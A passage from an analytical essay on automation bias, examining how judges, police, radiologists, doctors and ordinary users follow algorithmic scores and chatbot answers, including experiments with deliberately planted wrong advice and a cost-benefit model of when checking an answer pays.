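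If she is right, the judges followed the score selectively, accepting it when it matched what they already believed about a kind of defendant. A high rate of following the score for white defendants would then be poor evidence of deference. In Allegheny County, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that differences in how workers followed the tool worsened racial disparities.

Judges in Virginia receive risk scores when they sentence people for serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time. The judges could have become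 averse to the scores after seeing errors, or they may just have lost interest in a new form.

Stevenson and Doleac think the judges departed from the recommendations partly because they had other aims. A judge might accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old, and still give the 19-year-old a shorter sentence because she thinks young people are less to blame. She would not see this as overriding the score, because the score doesn't measure blame. Counting her decision as algorithm aversion would mistake a disagreement about the purpose of punishment for a failure to use good advice.

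Other departures are harder to defend in this way. Federal officers in the United States who supervise people after conviction can override the risk level that a tool assigns. *Risk Assessment Overrides* reports that nearly all of their overrides raised the risk level, particularly for people convicted of sex offences, and did not improve the tool's predictions. Accuracy is a fair test of these overrides because the officers were revising the prediction itself.

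### Police who rarely change the score

Spanish police seem to depart very rarely from the scores given by VioGén, a program that rates a woman's risk of further domestic abuse on a scale from none to extreme. When a woman reports domestic violence, an officer asks her a set of questions and enters the answers into the program. The score determines her protection. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, women with the lowest scores get an occasional discreet check, while those with the highest get an alarm button.

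Officers can change the rating but keep it about 95% of the time. Officials gave that figure in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), and Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also includes it. These may not be independent measurements, since AlgorithmWatch traces the same percentage to a 2014 study.

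Eticas concludes that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm, which would make the officer's approval a formality. The 95% agreement rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because some of the agreement may be coincidence. Officers also enter the answers that the algorithm scores. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger might resolve a doubtful answer in a way that raises the rating, without any override appearing in the records.

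A wrong rating can have terrible consequences. The New York Times reports that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after being assessed by VioGén. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. If most women receive low ratings, many of the deaths could fall in that group even when each woman's risk is smaller, so these figures do not show that the ratings were worthless. They also do not show how many of the 55 an officer working without the program would have recognised as being at higher risk. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), in The New York Times, reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025.

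Prison staff in Catalonia use a different program, RisCanvi, to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Their assessments match its result in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Some of that agreement may also be coincidence.

### Radiologists and wrong readings

Experiments on medical images show over-reliance more clearly because researchers can give wrong advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to give the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating,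 using figures from the review *Augmentation or erosion*.

| Radiologists' experience | When the AI rating was right | When the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without AI, and it exaggerates the harm because correct AI ratings probably helped with the images in the middle column. The radiologists also had an unusually good reason to trust the AI, because its first ten ratings were all correct, whereas people in the aversion experiments had watched a model make mistakes.

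In a smaller experiment, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI that raised some false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable on their own, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked something. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only 30 readings in each group, the lack of any change among the very experienced readers may be partly luck.

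Radiologists can also miss what an AI misses. In another mammography experiment, covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking provided direct evidence, which answer counts can't, that readers were checking less. They looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

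People may also follow a machine's estimate when they act, even if their own judgment differs from it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors categorised breast images and then chose the patient's care. When the risk estimate they saw was wrong, they followed it in choosing care 19.4% of the time even though they had categorised the image correctly. They categorised the image incorrectly but chose the right care in only 4.3% of evaluations. Asking the trainees only to categorise the images would have missed much of the estimate's influence.

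A biopsy or a later scan can often settle whether a mammogram was read correctly, so these error rates do not carry over to contested questions. The trainees' behaviour might carry over, since people can disagree with a machine's answer about a policy and still find it easier to act on it.

### What a departure costs

Officials can have reasons unrelated to accuracy for following a score. An office can make overriding the score more trouble than following it, as Allegheny County did by requiring a supervisor's approval. Since the county introduced the approval rule and the score together, the rise from 58% to 71% can't show which of them mattered. The technical fault allows a rough test of the rule, because it removed the mandatory label from some referrals that should have had it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated these unlabelled referrals about as often as the labelled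 ones, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the approval rule had strongly encouraged investigation, workers should have investigated the labelled referrals more often. This result is hard to reconcile with the rise after the launch, unless the tool also made workers read the records more carefully, or the fault mostly affected families whose danger was obvious.

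Heavy caseloads may have more effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and they think it helped that the hotline workers had time to look at the records themselves. But they did not compare busy and quiet periods. A full caseload can also limit how far officials follow a score. If a county can investigate only 45% of referrals, adding a family because of its score means leaving out another.

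Albright's more recent study of Kentucky provides the best evidence on blame. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges be lenient with lower-risk defendants by not setting money bail, which a defendant must post before leaving jail. The state already had an algorithm that assessed risk, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%.

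Albright suggests that it did so by reducing the judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge releases someone on her own judgment and he commits a crime, she has to answer for it. If the state recommended the release, she can point to the recommendation. She might also follow the recommendation because she takes it as a sign of what the state considers reasonable. Either way, she could follow it because it came from the state, without believing that the algorithm judged defendants better than she did.

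Fear of blame can also lead officials to override a score. Most of the federal officers' overrides raised the risk rating, and an officer has more to fear from a crime by someone she rated low-risk than from supervising a harmless person too closely. But rules that call for stricter supervision of sex offenders could produce the same pattern.

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making people feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias, which fits the earlier findings on pilots. The Kentucky results suggest that the effect depends on what officials expect to have to explain. A radiologist has a reason to examine the image herself if she must explain every missed cancer, but she has a reason to agree with the AI if her hospital makes her explain only her disagreements with it.

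## How often people accept wrong answers from chatbots

A chatbot explains its answers in prose, so a user can judge the explanation as well as the source, whereas an algorithmic score gives an official a number, usually without reasons. To test whether people judge the explanations, researchers in several experiments secretly supplied wrong answers. In most of the experiments, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received when they consulted the chatbot.

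In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

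Shaw and Nave ran three experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | n/a | 54.4% of puzzles | 52.8% of puzzles |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | n/a | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Solved the puzzle | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

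The 79.8% covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, which they did about half the time. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, people consulted it and followed that answer about 42% of the time.

Many people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answers would have made the same mistakes alone, because those answers were the tempting ones. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, the drop was about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it. That would mean roughly one in three of the wrong answers people took from the chatbot replaced a right answer, and the rest replaced mistakes they would have made anyway. Most errors that followed the misleading electrocardiogram readings in Hillson's trial would also have happened without them.

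Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a scale of 0 to 100. A little of this was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% without it. But people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. When Shaw and Nave measured confidence puzzle by puzzle in a later experiment, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

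### When people can say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) focuses on how often people decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Its five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

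Marcoccia and colleagues wanted the chatbot to be wrong, so they asked about details that people rarely write about online and chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore measure how people respond when a wrong answer is available, not how often chatbots mislead people in everyday life.

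In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to reply to about one request in ten, so the second experiment used stored wrong answers instead of live ones. The rate of "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically, much as an AI summary does, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

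People with the chatbot gave fewer right answers, which is more troubling than the fall in "I don't know" responses. That fall is not a bad sign in itself, since a good film encyclopedia would have had the same effect. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants. Some of them gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

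| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, no payment | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| Chatbot, no payment | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| No chatbot, payment | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot, payment | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

Without payment, the chatbot raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and about 17 from people who would have been right.

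When the chatbot's stored answers appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, only 7% of participants' answers were right, compared with 27% for people without the chatbot. Participants would have scored about the same, between about 6% and 11%, if they had copied every stored answer, because the scoring accepted one of them (a green turtle) and perhaps another (a white uniform).

In the third experiment, 812 people also reported how confident they were. Without the chatbot or payment, their average confidence was 30 out of 100 and they got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With the chatbot, confidence rose to 76 and accuracy fell to 10%.

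### Time limits, pay and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether time pressure makes people rely on a chatbot more by limiting about half of 485 people to 30 seconds per puzzle. Those people consulted the chatbot slightly less often than the others (50% of puzzles, compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, compared with 75%). They followed its right answers less often (67%, compared with 80%), perhaps because some ran out of time before they could enter them. The time limit had no reliable effect on how well people told right advice from wrong.

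Shaw and Nave's figures only partly support their conclusion that an accurate chatbot protects people from the effects of time pressure. The time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no chatbot and when the chatbot was right. People with an accurate chatbot still did better under pressure, but only because they had started from a higher level. Those who used the chatbot at least twice did lose less accuracy to the time limit than those who hardly used it, but they had chosen to use it and may have differed in other ways. A limit on the user's time is also different from a delay in the chatbot's reply, which may give the user a chance to think.

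In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 450 people 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they solved, and told them after each puzzle whether their answer was right. These people rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% among the others. They also followed 92% of its right answers, compared with 88%. This is good evidence that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since people who had merely become more suspicious would have rejected more right answers too.

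Wrong answers still lowered people's scores. On one puzzle that everyone did without the chatbot, people with pay and feedback scored 64%, compared with 42% for the others. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored 46%, compared with 31%. Wrong advice therefore lowered scores by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group. These comparisons are rough, because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they don't suggest that pay and feedback reduced the harm. The paid group thought harder in general, so they had more right answers that wrong advice could change.

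The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it cannot show which of them made people reject more wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues varied payment alone, and it had a fairly small effect. In their fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payment before every question, paid participants consulted the chatbot on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment, and said "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 2%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having a chatbot would weaken payment's effect on how often people said "I don't know", but the effect was similar with or without one.

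The payments were tiny, but so was the 30-pence fee for taking part. At 10 cents a question, the results in the table imply an average loss of 36 cents for people with the chatbot and 3 cents for people without it. The participants presumably didn't expect this. Paying people gives them a reason to avoid wrong answers but doesn't help them recognize those answers.

Feedback seems to have a much larger effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth tested how much the students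 still trusted it.

In the main test of feedback, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer to it. The table shows how many students it persuaded to abandon the right answer.

| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
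| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When given feedback, most students learned to stop following a chatbot that kept being wrong. They showed no sign of learning without it, and the difference between 38% and 48% was small enough to be due to chance.

In the first four conversations, when the chatbot disagreed with the students without feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They apparently noticed something wrong with many of the false arguments but didn't conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

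Feedback also worked less well on questions that students were unsure about. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, the fifth question was one of those each student had been least confident about. Even with feedback, 61% sided with a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row, when about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Some of them were right to do so, because the chatbot argued for the correct answer about half the time on this last question, but they had no way of knowing that. When there are only two choices and an adviser has always been wrong, it makes sense to pick the other answer. Without feedback, students followed the always-wrong chatbot 89% of the time and the always-right one 90% of the time.

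Students' trust in the chatbot tended to start high and fall when they saw errors, much as trust did in the experiments on algorithm aversion. Jones and colleagues had expected students to begin cautiously and become more trusting as the chatbot proved reliable.

### Personal traits and training

When participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong the other 7%. People who trusted AI more accepted more wrong answers. For each standard deviation of additional trust, the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than correcting it were about four times as high.

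However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles. Someone who had just relied on the chatbot seven times might report trusting it because they had relied on it, so the experiments cannot show that trust came first.

People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, accepted fewer wrong answers, perhaps partly because they already knew the right answers. But neither trait reliably predicted how often people followed the chatbot in the second experiment. Jones and colleagues also found that students who enjoyed effortful thinking were the best at resisting persuasion.

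Professional knowledge and training in the use of AI should help too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors had the original recommendations, while the other half had versions with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations.

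Three doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the doctors given bad advice did much worse in those cases but still chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time.

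The trial had no group without the chatbot, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped, but it does show that doctors were still susceptible to bad advice afterward.

### Whether "cognitive surrender" is something new

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as System 3. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgment. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning. They consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias, which they take to describe particular errors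 rather than a general dependence on machines.

Their experiments did not measure this loss of scrutiny directly. They counted a response as surrender when someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, and as offloading when someone rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. But a participant who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered. It is quite plausible that this happened, because more than half of the answers people gave without a chatbot were wrong, and the chatbot's mistakes were the tempting ones.

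Older ideas about automation bias seem to explain most of the results. They would predict that people often follow wrong advice, that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice, and that more trusting people follow it more. The students in Skitka's experiment and the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues often followed wrong advice, though neither experiment used a chatbot.

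In Shaw and Nave's feedback experiment, people who received feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers twice as often, but many continued to follow it. Shaw and Nave argue that this helps to separate surrender from a simple rule of thumb that AI is usually right, because seeing the chatbot's errors should weaken deference based on such a rule. The result is compatible with either explanation, since deference did weaken, and the feedback also showed that the chatbot was right about half the time, which gave anyone stuck on a puzzle some reason to try its answer.

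A stronger test would give people the same wrong answer from a chatbot and from some other source. Jones and colleagues came closer to this in their last experiment, in which either GPT-5 or another participant argued for an assigned answer. The chatbot persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65% of the time. But the chatbot's messages were about four times as long, so it may have been more persuasive because it wrote more, not because it was a machine. People with a human adviser could not tell whether the adviser was human, and those who thought it was an AI were persuaded about as often as those who didn't.

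The same researchers tested a plain message from "The LLM Assistant" that named an answer and gave no reasons. When students received no feedback, the message led 16% to 19% of them to switch from a correct, confident answer to the wrong one. A conversation with the chatbot did so 38% to 48% of the time. The label may explain part of the gap, because the instructions for the conversations mentioned only "an advisor", not an AI. But 94% of the people who talked to the chatbot in the last experiment recognised it as an AI. If these students did too, something in the conversation probably made most of the difference. The review *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent and assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. The comparison between messages and conversations gives this idea some support, although the conversations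 added reasons as well as fluency.

It also suggests that much of the students' error may have come from responding to the chatbot's bad arguments rather than from deference in the strict sense. People who defer to a chatbot need a reason to doubt it, but those persuaded by a bad argument need a better one. The term "cognitive surrender" covers both cases, so it describes the outcome without identifying the cause.

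### The case for following a usually reliable source

People who have found that chatbots usually get such questions right have good reason to accept an answer without checking it. They will sometimes be wrong, but checking everything takes time, and they might do worse on their own. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when a system is better than the person using it. In their first experiment, a right answer from the chatbot raised average accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14. If people had responded in the same way whatever its error rate, a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved their scores.

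Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this defence by using questions on which the chatbot was nearly always wrong. They argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because this one was unreliable. The study does show that people relied on the chatbot too much, since they accepted far more of its advice than its accuracy warranted. But the participants did not know how bad the chatbot was, and their experience of better ones may have given them fair reason to trust it.

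An experiment can answer the defence only by giving people evidence that the chatbot they are using is unreliable. Jones and colleagues gave their feedback groups this evidence. After seeing four errors, only 21% of students let the chatbot talk them out of an answer they were sure of, a share not reliably above chance. On questions they were unsure about, most still followed it. So the defence seems right about people who have no reason to doubt a chatbot, probably including most participants in these experiments. It does not apply to those who kept following one after seeing it fail repeatedly.

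### From the experiments to everyday use

People may follow wrong advice from chatbots less often in ordinary life than they did in these experiments. Little or nothing depended on the participants' answers, and even the doctors were diagnosing fictional patients. Many participants were students or members of an online research panel, although Shaw and Nave found much the same pattern in the laboratory and online. Participants had little reason to suspect that a researcher had tampered with the advice. The chatbots also rarely admitted uncertainty, whereas some chatbots do so in ordinary use.

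The experiments also limited people's ability to check answers. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted consulting outside sources. People at home can check other sources. The doctors could do something similar, and they probably resisted bad advice better than the puzzle solvers, though they also knew much more about the subject.

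Chatbots are also right much more often outside the laboratory. If a chatbot gets 5% of someone's questions wrong and she accepts 80% of those wrong answers, she accepts a wrong answer on 4% of her questions. But a chatbot's good record may make people less careful. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when a chatbot is usually right.

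Evidence from real medical practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ detectably either. The doctors may have kept using their own judgment, or the chatbot may have suggested roughly what they would have written anyway. Because nobody planted errors in the chatbot's assessments, the trial cannot show how the doctors would have responded to bad ones.

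None of these experiments used contested questions, so their rates apply to the fluoride voter only where the chatbot makes a checkable claim. If the chatbot misreports a trial's findings, these results suggest she will probably believe it unless she already knows better.

The finding about feedback probably applies best to her. Nobody will tell her after the vote whether she chose correctly, and there may be no correct answer to whether a town should be allowed to treat everyone's water. Her situation is closest to that of the students without feedback, who trusted a chatbot just as much after four wrong answers as after four right ones.

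A voter who already has a firm view might be harder to persuade than the study participants were. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were less easily persuaded when they were more confident at the start, and people can hold convictions about bodily freedom or public health more firmly than beliefs about physics. Experiments on moral advice test this more directly. An undecided voter has less protection, and the film experiments suggest that a fluent answer could make her feel ready to choose, whether or not she had good reason to be undecided.

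## How speed and low cost affect checking

The fluoride voter gets her answer within seconds and usually pays nothing for it. This could contribute to her deference in two ways. People may trust a fast answer more, and they may check a fast, cheap answer less. Either can be true without the other, because someone can have a low opinion of a free answer and still not bother to check it.

### Whether people trust fast answers more

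In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 American adults to complete short writing tasks with GPT-4o. Some produced text, such as a slogan, while others gave advice, such as a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist. The chatbot started replying after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group.

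People who waited 2 seconds for the machine's answers rated them as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also found the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 compared with 6.44). The delay had no reliable effect on how much people said they trusted the information, how many requests they sent or how often they copied the output.

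The differences are small, and the groups may not have been fully comparable. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people whose typical wait exceeded the assigned delay by more than 20%. An extra half second was enough to exclude someone from the 2-second group, while someone in the 20-second group could wait almost four extra seconds and stay in.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. NYU Tandon's own account of the study, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, warns that people may therefore trust slower systems too much. That could happen, but in this experiment a longer wait did not raise people's trust ratings.

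People also treat time as a sign of quality when they judge human work. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, describe an earlier experiment in which people compared two paintings by the same artist and rated a painting more highly if told it had taken her 18 hours rather than 4.

Efendić and colleagues found the opposite with algorithms. In one experiment, 486 people imagined working as sales officers and received predictions from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm, some immediately and some after a long pause. On a seven-point scale, people rated the accuracy of the colleague's slow predictions at 4.85 and his fast ones at 3.34. They rated the algorithm's slow predictions at 4.69 and its fast ones at 4.91. About four in five thought that predicting sales was hard for a person, and about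 as many thought it was easy for an algorithm. A fast prediction from a colleague therefore suggests too little effort on a hard task, but extra effort by an algorithm on an easy task is no reason to rate its prediction more highly.

The preference for fast algorithms also held when money was at stake. Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches and let them pick three. People would earn five pence for each pick that came true. The algorithm had supposedly taken about one to three seconds over some predictions and about 11 to 13 over others. People chose the fast ones 63.5% of the time. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league, than among Britons.

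Another of the experiments suggests that slow predictions reduce trust in an algorithm, rather than fast ones increasing it. People were more inclined to drop the algorithm and ask a colleague when its prediction came slowly (3.90 out of 7) than when it came quickly (3.48). A separate group who were told nothing about timing scored 3.54, almost the same as for fast predictions. So people seem to expect an algorithm to be quick and to trust it less when it isn't.

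The difficulty of the question may explain some of the difference between these results and those of Tan and colleagues. When Efendić and colleagues told people that a prediction was very difficult because little information was available, people judged slow predictions to be more accurate than fast ones. That result combines human and algorithmic advisers, and slowness helped the humans more. Across easy and difficult predictions together, slowness had no reliable effect on how accurate people thought the algorithms were. Helping a friend choose a career seems harder than forecasting sales. Deciding how to vote on fluoride presumably seems hard too, so people may find a chatbot slightly less credible if it answers instantly. However, none of these experiments involved a contested question, and Efendić and colleagues leave open how response time affects trust in moral advice.

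Their results also bear on the survival quiz by Amiot and colleagues, in which the supposed chatbot was faster and more influential than the supposed human. At least for predictions, a slow reply helps a human adviser more than a fast reply helps an algorithm. The difference in speed may therefore have narrowed the gap in influence rather than created it.

People may still prefer to use fast systems. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the fastest agent and rejected the slowest. This preference matters because people can defer only to systems they consult, and slow consultations helped keep doctors from using the early diagnostic programs.

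### Free advice and paid advice

Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, found that people follow free advice less than advice they have paid for, which suggests that a low price does not make advice more persuasive. She asked 73 students to date events in American history, offered them advice and let them revise their estimates. The advice was free for one set of 15 questions and cost $4, or about 27 cents an answer, for the other. All of it came from randomly chosen people who had answered the same questions earlier and knew no more than the students did.

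Students who took the free advice gave it an average weight of 0.46, while those who bought advice gave it 0.72. Adviser and student were equally well informed, so the best weight would have been about 0.5, close to what the free advice received. Under the averaging model that Liu and Sinchaisri use, the buyers treated a random stranger as about two and a half times as precise as themselves.

The same students gave the free advice a weight of only about 0.4, which suggests that the buyers were not simply less sure of their own answers. In a second experiment, Gino removed the choice and gave 88 people both kinds of advice, charging them for one. The weights were 0.62 for paid advice and 0.42 for free. In a third, according to The Psychologist, students took even more account of advice when it cost more. Gino attributes this to the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of trying to justify money already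 spent. The students had spending to justify, because an estimate within ten years of the true date earned 40 cents and the advice had to bring ten more of the 15 estimates into range to cover its price.

Free advice reached more people, though. In the first experiment, 95% of the students accepted free advice, while 56% bought paid advice. If students who declined advice gave it no weight, the average weight across all the students was about 0.44 for free advice and 0.40 for paid. Making advice free reduced its influence on each person who received it but left its total influence about the same. A chatbot's price may also matter mostly because it affects how many questions people ask.

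These findings need independent confirmation. Other researchers have alleged that several of Gino's later papers contain falsified data, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors project documents where the data in her papers came from, and its page on this paper, *Living #136*, has no statement from her. A high price also does not always make people more likely to use advice. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) let 1,503 people submit either their own score on a task or that of a higher-scoring adviser, and found that participants used relatively highly paid advisers less. The participants did not pay the advisers themselves, so they had no sunk cost to justify.

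On this evidence, speed and low cost do not make an answer more credible in general, but they may still make people less likely to check it.

### When a check is worth making

Suppose that p is the chance, in the user's own estimation, that an answer is wrong. Let L be the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, and c the cost of checking. If she doesn't check, she expects to lose p × L. If she does, she pays c and still loses L when the check misses the error, which comes to c + (1 − d) × p × L. Checking is the better choice when

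d × p × L > c

Suppose the voter asks a chatbot for the deadline to register. She thinks the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and missing the vote would be as bad for her as losing $20. The election office's website would almost certainly expose a mistake, so d is 0.95. Checking it would take two minutes. Tan and colleagues paid $4 for a session that typically lasted 25 minutes, or about 16 cents a minute. At that rate, her two minutes are worth 32 cents. The expected benefit of checking is 0.95 × 0.05 × $20, or 95 cents, which is more than the time is worth, so she should check.

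Now suppose she asks how to vote. This question has no agreed correct answer, so an error here means roughly a recommendation she would reject if she had heard the best case on each side. She puts the chance of an error at 30% and the loss from one at $20, as before. But reading one more article will seldom show her which side is right, so she sets d at 0.05. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.30 × $20, or 30 cents, which would not justify even a two-minute check. A fair reading of the other side might take 20 minutes and cost her $3.20. She thinks this answer is six times as likely to be wrong as the one about the deadline, but she has less reason to check it.

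She can do better by dividing the question up. If the chatbot's argument depends on what a particular trial found, she can usually check the published trial to see whether the chatbot reported the result correctly, and d is high again. On a contested question, checking is worthwhile mainly for the factual claims. The formula also leaves out other reasons to read further, such as wanting to understand the dispute or defend her vote to a neighbour.

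It also assumes that a check never makes things worse, which is doubtful where the evidence is disputed. If f is the chance that checking leads her to abandon a sound answer, the condition becomes (d × p − f × (1 − p)) × L > c. With her figures for the vote, she would do better not to check if f were above about 2%, even if c were zero. Doctors using the diagnostic programs Iliad and QMR abandoned correct diagnoses about one time in seven, so this is a realistic danger whenever people consult a second source they can't easily assess.

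The speed and price of an answer can affect checking only by changing one of the formula's terms, since neither is a term itself. The experiments on delay suggest that their effect on p is modest. They probably affect checking more by changing which questions people ask. People who have to pay for an answer, or spend half an hour getting it, will ask mostly about things that matter to them. Once answers are quick and free, they will also ask about trifles, for which L is small and checking is rarely worth the effort. The share of answers they check would then fall even if they were as careful as ever about the important ones.

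The effort required to check an answer affects how much people rely on it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. How often people accepted wrong suggestions depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance because they don't make the answer easier to verify. A person can check a suggested route against the walls of a maze, but can't check an explanation of why a town should fluoridate its water in the same way.

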